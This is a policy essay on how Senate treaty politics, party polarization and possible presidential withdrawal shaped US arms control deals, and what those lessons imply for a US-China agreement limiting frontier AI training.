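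In principle, a senator could endorse a treaty in exchange for a bridge in their home state, but they would then have trouble persuading colleagues that the treaty was safe. More weapons of a type the treaty does not cover are easier to defend, because they offset part of the cut the treaty requires.

### Why polarization raises the price

Polarization widens the gap between a Democratic president's views on defence and those of the pivotal senator. It also gives senators in the other party more to gain from denying the president a success. Kreps and colleagues point out that a senator with this partisan motive behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator without it, so observers can rarely tell the two apart.

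Suppose that polarization lowers the pivotal senator's limit in the example from 30% to 22%, and the endorser's from 20% to 10%. The president now has to make concessions at home to win support for a 20% cut that the endorser would once have supported without them. No concession can secure a cut of more than 22%, so no treaty is possible if the rival insists on at least 25%.

Presidents once considered moderates may now count as doves, because the senators whose votes they need have moved away from them. Some will refuse to make the concessions those senators want and will make an executive agreement instead. The model predicts that this will hurt Democratic presidents most, which fits the drop in Republican votes for their treaties.

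### SALT I and SALT II

Nixon's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union produced two agreements in 1972. One limited each country to two missile defence sites, and the other restricted new long-range missiles for five years. Democrats held 55 Senate seats and were fighting Nixon over Vietnam War funding, but his officials had heard by January that no more than 20 senators would oppose a deal.

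Nixon did most of his bargaining inside his own government. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, made a broad programme of new weapons a fairly explicit condition of their support for arms control, according to Miller (1984) in *Politics over Promise*. They got money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, but Nixon gave up little. Henry Kissinger later described these as steps the administration was "determined to do anyway".

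Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, was the leading hawk in the Senate. He objected that the Soviet Union could keep more missiles than the United States, but settled for an amendment for equal limits in any later treaty. Nixon's aide Alexander Haig expected trouble from right-wing Republicans but noted that they had "nowhere else to go".

Jimmy Carter had a much harder time with SALT II. He had looked forward in his inaugural address to eliminating nuclear weapons, and had then cancelled the B-1 bomber. When he signed the treaty in June 1979, many senators already thought he was soft on defence. After the 1978 elections, one of his officials, Madeleine Albright, had calculated that he needed the votes of 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

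Carter's officials looked for a hawk to endorse the treaty. Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to be president, and two White House aides predicted that he would make the administration pay a "huge and well-publicized price". Baker came out against the treaty in June.

That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn offered to support the treaty if Carter increased the defence budget substantially. In August, he and two colleagues asked for real growth of at least 4 to 5% a year, instead of the 3% Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4% on 12 December. Five days later, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to complain that America's military position was still slipping.

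Events then made the treaty look less safe. Over the summer, an American dispute about a Soviet brigade in Cuba became public and delayed the Senate's hearings. In late December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who judged that the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in the second half of August.

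Nobody can check that judgement, and other evidence suggests that the treaty was in more trouble. Miller reports that senators who sympathised with it were glad to avoid a vote once they saw how strongly the public opposed it. In a March 1979 poll by the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against the treaty, only 20% of respondents supported it as it stood. Nunn does not fit the model perfectly, since a standard measure of senators' voting records places him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. But his demands show the premium clearly, because Carter had already satisfied the Joint Chiefs and still had to offer more than the Pentagon had asked for.

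### The Moscow Treaty and New START

In 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to reduce each country's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within ten years. The treaty, which took five months to negotiate, had no inspections of its own and relied on those in START I. It also allowed both countries to store warheads instead of destroying them.

John Kerry, a Democratic senator, called the 2002 Moscow Treaty "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". His attempt to strengthen its verification terms failed by 50 votes to 45. Joe Biden was among those who wanted no amendments. No senator voted against the treaty itself. Democrats who favoured arms control thought a weak treaty was better than none, and Republicans trusted Bush.

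Barack Obama's officials expected New START to pass as easily. It lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads but counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried, so by some measures it required less than Bush's treaty. It also provided for its own inspections, because those in START I had expired. Obama needed at least nine Republican votes.

Republicans objected that New START might restrict missile defence and ignored short-range weapons, of which Russia had about ten times as many as the United States. Some objections were about Obama himself. Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama argued that a president who believed in abolishing nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator. Michael McFaul, who worked for Obama at the time, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal.

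Republican senators relied on one of their leaders, Jon Kyl of Arizona, to bargain for them. The administration contacted Kyl at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. Kyl wanted newer nuclear weapons and facilities, so Obama promised $80 billion for modernization when he submitted the treaty in May 2010. After Republicans did well in that year's midterm elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the ten-year total to about $85 billion.

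Kyl still withdrew his support. Obama kept offering the money and won the endorsement of Bob Corker, a conservative Republican from Tennessee. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents also endorsed the treaty in a newspaper article. It passed with six more votes than it needed.

The two treaties had similar terms, but Obama had to offer much more than Bush did and still got far fewer votes. Different circumstances may explain some of this. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and senators had reason to examine a new inspection system more closely than an old one. Obama also accepted that some modernization was necessary, so not all of the $85 billion was a concession.

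### Reagan, Gorbachev and public opinion

Voters, like senators, usually know less than the president about a rival's intentions, so they too should find a hawk's peace offer easier to believe. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this in an experiment for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). Goldfien lists it among several studies that found more public support for cooperation with a rival when a hawkish leader pursues it. Cold War polls show a similar pattern. Approval of Carter's policy towards the Soviet Union fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Ronald Reagan's rose when he began to negotiate.

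Reagan had attacked arms control for years and called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" before he signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The Senate approved it 93 to 5. Goldfien considers this a puzzle, although it looks like the best example of a hawk's advantage. Gorbachev was a dove who behaved like one, and the Cold War might not have ended without him.

Goldfien argues that a hawk's credibility matters only where voters can remove a leader. Gorbachev faced no competitive election, so he could make bold offers and replace hardliners such as his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without worrying about looking weak. His enthusiasm made it easier for Reagan to cooperate. Gorbachev also had a reason to deal with Reagan, who could get an agreement accepted at home. After Reagan died, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of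 the American people".

Goldfien finds the same combination in the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s, when Anwar Sadat, an autocratic dove, negotiated with Menachem Begin, an elected hawk. Both cases ended in agreement, so researchers would also need to study rivalries that continued to find out whether such pairs succeed more often than others. If Goldfien is right, a hawk in the White House is not enough for an agreement with China, which may also depend on who governs in Beijing.

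### What the bargains cost

Arms control did not stop the superpowers from building weapons. According to Miller, the number of American warheads in service doubled between 1971 and 1980, and the Soviet number tripled. Neither of Nixon's agreements limited how many warheads each missile could carry. The Joint Chiefs opposed a ban on missiles with several warheads, and Miller thinks Nixon did not pursue one partly because they would have demanded too much in return for their support.

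Presidents added to this problem when they agreed to build other weapons to get a treaty ratified. While Carter was negotiating with hawks in 1979, three senators warned him that building weapons outside the treaty would violate its spirit. Obama faced similar complaints from the left. Such a deal may still limit the most dangerous weapons, but the total reduction is smaller than it appears from the treaty.

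A large Senate majority did not guarantee that a treaty would last, either. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, 30 years after the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. Donald Trump withdrew it from the INF Treaty in 2019, after his administration and Obama's had accused Russia of violating that treaty.

Presidents also made most of these bargains while few voters were following them. Shortly before the vote on New START, the Pew Research Center found that most Americans supported it, but 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% had heard nothing. Kreps and colleagues therefore leave voters out of their model. An exception was the mass campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s, which Miller describes as a reaction against experts who managed the arms race instead of ending it.

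This record gives some support to Leicht's view that politicians can negotiate precise agreements more easily when the public is not paying attention. Obama could offer money for warheads with little risk of losing supporters. But low public attention did not prevent party conflict, since 68% of the Republicans who voted on New START opposed it. Miller's account of the 1980s suggests that the public can push for or against arms control, depending on whether people fear nuclear war or the rival country more.

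A president seeking an AI treaty would probably have to offer side payments to more people than one seeking an arms control treaty. Few interest groups lobby on arms control, and most of those that do have ideological motives. Kreps and colleagues note that when an issue affects the profits of particular industries, as trade does, lobbyists inform Congress themselves. More people then need a side payment, and the president has less of an information advantage. Frontier AI fits that description, since its companies spend heavily on elections and understand the technology better than the government does.

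It may also be hard to find a suitable concession to hawks. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama promised weapons that their treaties did not cover. With an AI treaty, the obvious offer would be more money for military AI, but the chips and researchers it paid for could also help train the models that the treaty was meant to limit. A rival might reasonably see that funding as preparation for cheating.

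### The end of New START

New START took effect in 2011 with a ten-year term, and in 2021 Biden and Putin extended it by five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a joint limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades.

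The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises Trump for letting New START lapse without trying to negotiate a successor. Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits, but Trump declined because he wanted a better agreement that included China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

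The parties' disagreement over New START in 2010 does not seem to have caused the treaty's end. The treaty could not be extended again, and Biden's administration had broken off talks with Moscow on nuclear stability after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A Republican president could have accepted Putin's offer, probably without a Senate vote, and chose not to. The weapons modernization programme that helped secure the treaty has continued since it ended.

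On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Reagan and Gorbachev first used in 1985. They set no limits on weapons, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no date for the dialogue to begin. The five recognised nuclear powers had gone further in a joint statement in January 2022, which also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal.

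China has little reason to accept equal limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has traditionally refused to negotiate until both countries make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat that condition, which may mean China is slightly more willing to negotiate.

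If talks led to a treaty, Trump would need many Democratic votes to reach two thirds of the Senate. Democrats have supported every major arms treaty a Republican president has put to them. But their Senate leader, Charles Schumer, called the Shenzhen meeting "a historic embarrassment" and accused Trump of bowing to America's adversaries. Schumer was criticizing the summit rather than a limit on weapons, so he might still vote for a good treaty. Still, his reaction suggests that Trump lacks part of Nixon's advantage, which depended on senators believing that the president was reluctant to make deals with rivals.

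## Does the shared aim of beating China help cooperation on AI?

Most Democrats and Republicans in Congress want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. They have voted together to restrict what Chinese companies can buy, and security arguments also win Republican support for testing American models. But an agreement with China would limit American companies too, and a politician who has promised to beat China would find such an agreement hard to defend. By late November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had announced no limit on frontier models.

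### What both parties vote for

In April 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report that called DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, a threat to American security and recommended tighter controls on chip exports. That December, Congress passed a defence policy act by 312 votes to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate. One provision lets the government restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to Chinese customers who use American chips over the internet.

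Later that month, the House foreign affairs committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. Donald Trump had recently said that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips there, so members of both parties were trying to restrain a Republican president. Some of his advisers thought America would keep its lead more easily if Chinese companies depended on American chips. So politicians who share the aim of beating China can still disagree about how to do it.

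Both parties have also supported domestic chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises them, passed with votes from both. Trump called for its repeal in 2025, but Republicans in Congress instead raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%.

These measures hold China back or help American companies move faster. None of them requires an American company to delay a model, so the votes don't show that either party would accept a limit on both countries.

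### Why restraint looks like a concession

In the invented example of two rival governments, restraint made sense only if the rival was likely enough to keep its promise. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time while the value of mutual restraint stays at 4.

| How the government sees the contest | Lead | Race | Holding back alone | Confidence in the rival it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
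| Original example | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| It values a lead more | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| It fears falling behind more | 3 | 2 | −2 | 80% |
| It fears an uncontrolled race more | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Talk of beating China pushes politicians towards the second and third rows. If they come to value a lead at 4 or more, no promise from Beijing will be good enough. Warnings that a race could end in disaster for both countries push politicians towards the last row. Inspections help in every case, because they give each government more reason to believe the other.

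Any limit on AI is also hard to defend in domestic politics, because opponents can call it a gift to Beijing and supporters cannot point to the catastrophe it prevented. Democrats can make this attack as easily as Republicans, as Charles Schumer did when he accused Trump of bowing to adversaries in Shenzhen.

The shared position also leaves American negotiators with less to offer. China wants better access to advanced chips, so an obvious deal would be to loosen export controls in exchange for limits on frontier AI. The votes in Congress suggest that many members of both parties would object.

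### Whether a foreign threat unites the parties

*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) found little support for the idea that a rising China will unite Americans. Some scholars and commentators expect it to, as they believe the Soviet Union did. In theory, a threat could unite the parties by giving both the same alarming information about an adversary, or by making people think of themselves as Americans first and partisans second.

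Myrick collected speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 about 30 countries that had set off 71 security crises for the United States. Speeches provide more evidence than votes. Between 2000 and 2015, members made 4,468 speeches about North Korea but held only 18 recorded votes on it. Myrick trained software to guess a speaker's party from the words used. Accuracy of 50%, no better than chance, would mean the parties sounded alike, while 100% would mean the software could always tell them apart.

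When Myrick compared speeches about the same country at different times, the software was about 1.2 percentage points less accurate during a crisis. When she compared different countries within the same Congress, that difference disappeared. In the early twentieth century, members sounded less partisan about a country during a crisis with it, but in recent crises they have sounded slightly more partisan. This change is uncertain because it depends on a handful of crises before 1940.

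In Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012, Republicans and Democrats moved closer in their approval of the president during a crisis, but about half of that effect had gone by the next poll, typically a week or two later. Election years widened the gap by about twice as much as crises narrowed it. The unity that followed the terrorist attacks of September 2001 also faded, and within two years the approval gap was the largest Gallup had yet recorded.

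In June 2019 Myrick ran an experiment with 2,500 Americans. A fifth of them read nothing about China, and the rest read a summary of real intelligence findings on the threat it posed. Myrick told half of these readers that the findings came from nonpartisan experts and the other half that they came from the Trump administration.

Republicans and Democrats who read the experts' version differed about a third as much in how threatening they found China as those who read nothing. Those who read the Trump version differed about twice as much as those who read nothing, because Republicans became more alarmed and Democrats did not. Neither version significantly reduced dislike of the other party.

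The finding about Trump may be out of date. Other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, and added a version of the warning attributed to the Biden administration. Supporters of both parties became more favourable to tough policies towards China, whoever gave the warning, though their dislike of the other party still did not fall. The researchers suggest that views on policy shifted in both parties because the parties had by then come to agree that China was a threat.

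A warning about China can move both parties in the same direction, but not necessarily towards an agreement with its government. Restricting scientific exchange with China was one of the policies that gained support in 2023, but two governments that wanted to check each other's AI systems would need more contact between their experts.

### What voters would give up

In the September Politico poll, people were split on slowing down if it meant falling behind, and Goddard noted that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,002 voters, who were almost evenly divided on working with other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers 3,488 adults surveyed in June.

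| Question | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate with other countries on AI regulation (Balara) | 51% | about 40% | about 60% |
| Act independently (Balara) | 49% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Extremely or very important that the US leads in AI (Pew Research Center) | 43% | 54% | 34% |
| Not too or not at all important (Pew Research Center) | 22% | 14% | 29% |
| China is more advanced (Pew Research Center) | 36% | 30% | 43% |
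| The US is more advanced (Pew Research Center) | 12% | 17% | 9% |

Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about coordinating with other countries on AI than about regulating it. In the same May survey, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted rules to protect the public interest ahead of innovation, a gap of six points, compared with about 20 points on coordination. A campaign for an international agreement would therefore start with less Republican support than a campaign for domestic rules.

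Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is already ahead, but less likely to think American leadership matters. In the Pew survey, opinions on the importance of American leadership differ even more by age than by party. 26% of adults under 30 consider it extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over.

People care less about the race with China when pollsters don't ask them to choose. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 80% of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. The parties were divided over competition but not over human control, as Labow found.

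These polls measure support for a treaty only indirectly. Politico asked about slowing down and possibly falling behind, but a treaty would slow China too. Someone could reject a pause by the United States alone and still accept equal limits on both countries. People who favour coordinating with "other countries" may be thinking of allies such as Britain rather than China.

### Republican support for testing models

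Security arguments about dangerous models persuade many Republicans. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters in May for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies both parties for AI safeguards. It found that 83% were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could use advanced AI to harm Americans, and 77% supported a plan for the government to test advanced systems for security risks before release. Given three approaches to oversight, 71% wanted the law to require independent testing, 17% preferred voluntary tests by companies and 12% wanted no testing standards.

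Republicans also accepted that tests could delay a product. In the same survey, 81% thought the government should be able to hold back a system that security experts considered a serious cyber or biological threat. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that, among the public as a whole, nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

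ARI's survey of Republicans also found that 77% would support Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, while 9% were opposed. In the Fox survey a week later, about 60% of Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. But ARI asked about Trump forcing China to accept "American rules", including measures to stop terrorists from building biological weapons, and did not mention limits on American companies. The answers suggest that Republicans would welcome an agreement that Trump presented as a victory, but they don't show how Republicans would react to one that treated both countries equally.

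Support for testing AI at home doesn't always extend to cooperation abroad. In 2025 Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a law that would make companies submit advanced models to government evaluation. The same year, Hawley introduced a bill to cut ties between American and Chinese AI development, including joint research. The two proposals are consistent, because a government can test a model for its ability to help terrorists whether or not China does the same. But a limit on how powerful models may become is much less attractive if only one country follows it.

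### Hawks who could defend an agreement

An AI agreement would probably need hawks to endorse it, as arms treaties did, and a dovish president might have to make more concessions than a hawkish one to win their support.

A few well-known security figures have supported restraint on AI in general. In a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison urged the United States and China to begin talks on AI arms control. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Neither the article nor the statement endorses a particular treaty, and Washington and Beijing have not published a draft limit on frontier AI for hawks to assess.

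Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the administration's most visible supporter of AI talks with China, and Republican voters seem to like his approach. In the ARI survey, 71% preferred his promise to "make sure that things stay safe", while 12% preferred David Sacks' call to let companies get on with it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who dismissed the September warnings as a "doom loop", would be much harder to persuade.

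Some hawks already support technology that could help inspectors verify an AI agreement. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, who organised the letter to Iran's leaders, introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. He wanted to stop smuggling, but inspectors would also need to know where large numbers of chips were. China would probably resist a system controlled by Washington. That July, its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible tracking features in the company's chips. The two governments would need a method that neither could use to spy on the other.

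### Where talks with China stand

American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Their officials discussed the subject again during trade consultations in September, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasted these discussions with Trump's public rejection of new safeguards.

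Later that month, Trump received Xi at the White House. They agreed to create a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to reveal, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs.

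A warning channel is easier to accept than a limit, because neither government has to give up a capability. It could still help if an AI system escaped its developers' control or one country mistook an accident for an attack. Its value would depend on both governments quickly admitting embarrassing failures.

Before the next summit, Bessent said in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour could make both countries safer, but the details might also help a rival improve its models or find their weaknesses.

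Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to an interview with Bessent reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This covers more decisions than Biden's agreement on nuclear weapons, but a commander might satisfy it by approving an AI system's choice in a few seconds. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on minimum safeguards, but didn't say what they were.

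Washington had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting, according to the same report. Disputes over chips remained unresolved afterwards, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

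## How would party turnover affect an international agreement on AI?

Any new American president could withdraw from an AI agreement that the previous one had signed. An agreement meant to last 16 years would probably survive if presidents from a party hostile to it rarely withdrew, but would probably fail within eight years if they usually did. An American exit would alarm other countries more than an exit from the Paris Agreement, because companies could resume large training runs within months.

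### What states and companies would have to do

Researchers have been drafting international limits on frontier AI for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training AI with more than an agreed amount of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full draft agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

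Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². By 2025, companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). People could keep using those models, but any new model would have to be trained with less than a tenth of the computation used for any of them.

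Owners of AI chips would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a site that inspectors could monitor. Governments would track new chips from the factory and ban research that made training much more efficient. A state suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the consent of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Each country would also use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other.

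Private companies would have to do most of the work of complying, possibly for decades. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests a shorter commitment that would cap training while a new organisation works out when countries could safely relax the cap.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | NATO members and China |
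| Length | No end date; review every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | Four months |
| Duties of a state that leaves | Give up or disable its large chip clusters | None proposed |

### The right to leave

Both proposals let a state withdraw because of "extraordinary events", a phrase from nuclear treaties. In the MIRI draft, each state decides for itself whether such events have put its supreme interests at risk, so a new president could probably find grounds to withdraw.

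Finke chose a four-month notice period because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. But the same clause would let an American president who gave notice on 20 January 2029 resume unlimited training that May. With 12 months' notice, the president would have to wait until January 2030, when three years of the term would remain.

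A long notice period can keep a country in an agreement if an election during that period changes the government. A 1948 law requires the United States to give a year's notice before leaving the World Health Organization. Donald Trump gave notice in 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it before it took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023). Trump started the process again on his first day back in office in 2025, with no presidential election due before the year was up.

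Scher and colleagues propose much harsher penalties for leaving. The departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. A president who opposed the agreement would be unlikely to surrender America's chips, and China would take an enormous risk by attacking data centers in a nuclear-armed country. These penalties would deter smaller states more than the United States or China.

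### The odds of surviving four terms

Suppose, for illustration, that a party hostile to the agreement holds the presidency in half of all terms and withdraws with probability *w* in each term it holds. The chance of withdrawal in any term is then 0.5*w*, and the chance that the agreement survives four terms is (1 − 0.5*w*)⁴.

| Chance that a hostile president withdraws (*w*) | Survives one term | Survives two terms | Survives four terms |
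|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 36% | 13% |

The value of *w* might be close to 0.1 if the hostile party merely disliked the agreement, and close to 0.8 if its voters saw leaving it as a test of loyalty. Nobody has measured *w* for AI. A mass movement would matter here mainly by changing *w*. It could raise *w* by associating the agreement with one party, or lower it by making voters in both parties angry at any president who withdrew from the agreement.

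In the invented example of two rival governments, each had to be about 67% sure that the other would hold back. If a partner needs to be that sure an agreement will last one term, it can accept a *w* of up to 0.67. If it needs to be that sure the agreement will last four terms, it can accept a *w* of only about 0.19.

The formula also assumes that what happens in one term does not affect the next, but the order in which the parties hold office can change the result. If *w* is 0.8 and the parties alternate at every election, there would be two hostile presidents in four terms, and the agreement would survive both only 4% of the time. If one hostile president instead served eight years and decided only once whether to keep the agreement, it would survive 20% of the time.

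The agreement would be less likely to survive if the supportive party or China might also leave. If China had a 5% chance of leaving in each four-year period, the best figure in the table would fall from 81% to 66%. A hostile president could also stay in the agreement but stop enforcing it.

The formula treats *w* as fixed, though it would probably change over time. Both parties might come to accept an agreement that had lasted for years, as they did with America's Cold War alliances. But if no catastrophe occurred, voters might decide that the danger had been exaggerated and resent missing out on better medicines or faster growth.

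Finally, the formula treats a withdrawal as permanent, but Biden brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement within weeks of taking office. Rejoining an AI agreement would repair less of the damage than rejoining Paris did, because a president can stop new training but cannot easily recall a dangerous model that others have copied.

### How quickly a country could restart

A country that leaves an arms treaty usually needs years to build new missiles or submarines. A few more years of American emissions make a small difference to climate change, which builds up over decades. If an AI agreement ended, the chips could still be in working data centers, so countries might be able to resume AI development quickly.

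Scher and colleagues accept this danger because they want people to keep using existing AI. They admit this choice may leave a short "breakout time", the time a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to ignore the agreement. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of current AI.

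Research could make a restart still more dangerous. Better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years under a cap, a permitted training run could match one that would have needed about 243 times as much computing power at the start. A country that then left the agreement could use the better methods on all its chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training, although research is harder to monitor than a data center.

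R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues against signing any agreement, because a research programme that obeys an AI treaty looks the same as one that breaks it, so a country that complied would fall behind one that cheated. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and that satellites can detect the buildings and power lines that so many chips require. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one, so inspectors need physical access.

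Withdrawal by a new president is easier to detect than secret cheating, because candidates announce their plans and the agreement requires notice. But if each candidate had an even chance of winning and the hostile one was 80% likely to withdraw if elected, China would face a 40% chance of an American exit and might start preparing for it before the vote. Americans could take those preparations as evidence of cheating, and the agreement could then end even if the supportive candidate won.

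Companies could protect the agreement or undermine it. Those that had built businesses around existing models might not want to restart an expensive race. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. But companies would still own their chips under the MIRI draft, so they could earn more if a president let them train larger models. Finke also warns that developers who expected a cap to expire would use the time to prepare for a burst of training.

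### Whether a short agreement would still be useful

A five-year agreement signed at the start of a presidency would span only one change of president. Even if the successor gave notice immediately, Finke's four-month rule would keep the agreement in force for four years and four months. If the president signed it a year before leaving office, the successor could end it 16 months after it was signed.

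The United States has used a short agreement this way before. In 1972 it signed the five-year SALT I Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union as a stopgap while the two countries negotiated a permanent one.

How much a five-year pause would help depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They want the option of stopping for decades, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A short agreement would still give safety researchers more time and let inspectors test their methods. But if companies spent those years building data centers and nobody made much progress on safety, the world could be in more danger when the agreement ended than when it began.

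### Treaty, law, executive agreement or pledge

| Form | What it takes to get | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | In practice, a decision by the president |
| Agreement approved by a law | A majority in both houses, and usually 60 Senate votes to end debate | The president can probably leave the agreement, but only Congress can repeal the law |
| Executive agreement made by the president alone | The president's decision | The next president's decision |
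| Voluntary pledge | A promise by governments or companies | A decision to stop keeping it |

A treaty is by far the hardest kind of agreement to get, but only slightly harder than the others for a president to leave. In the nineteenth century, Congress usually took part in ending treaties. Presidents began to end them alone around 1900, and this later became normal, according to the Congressional Research Service. When members of Congress sued to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case.

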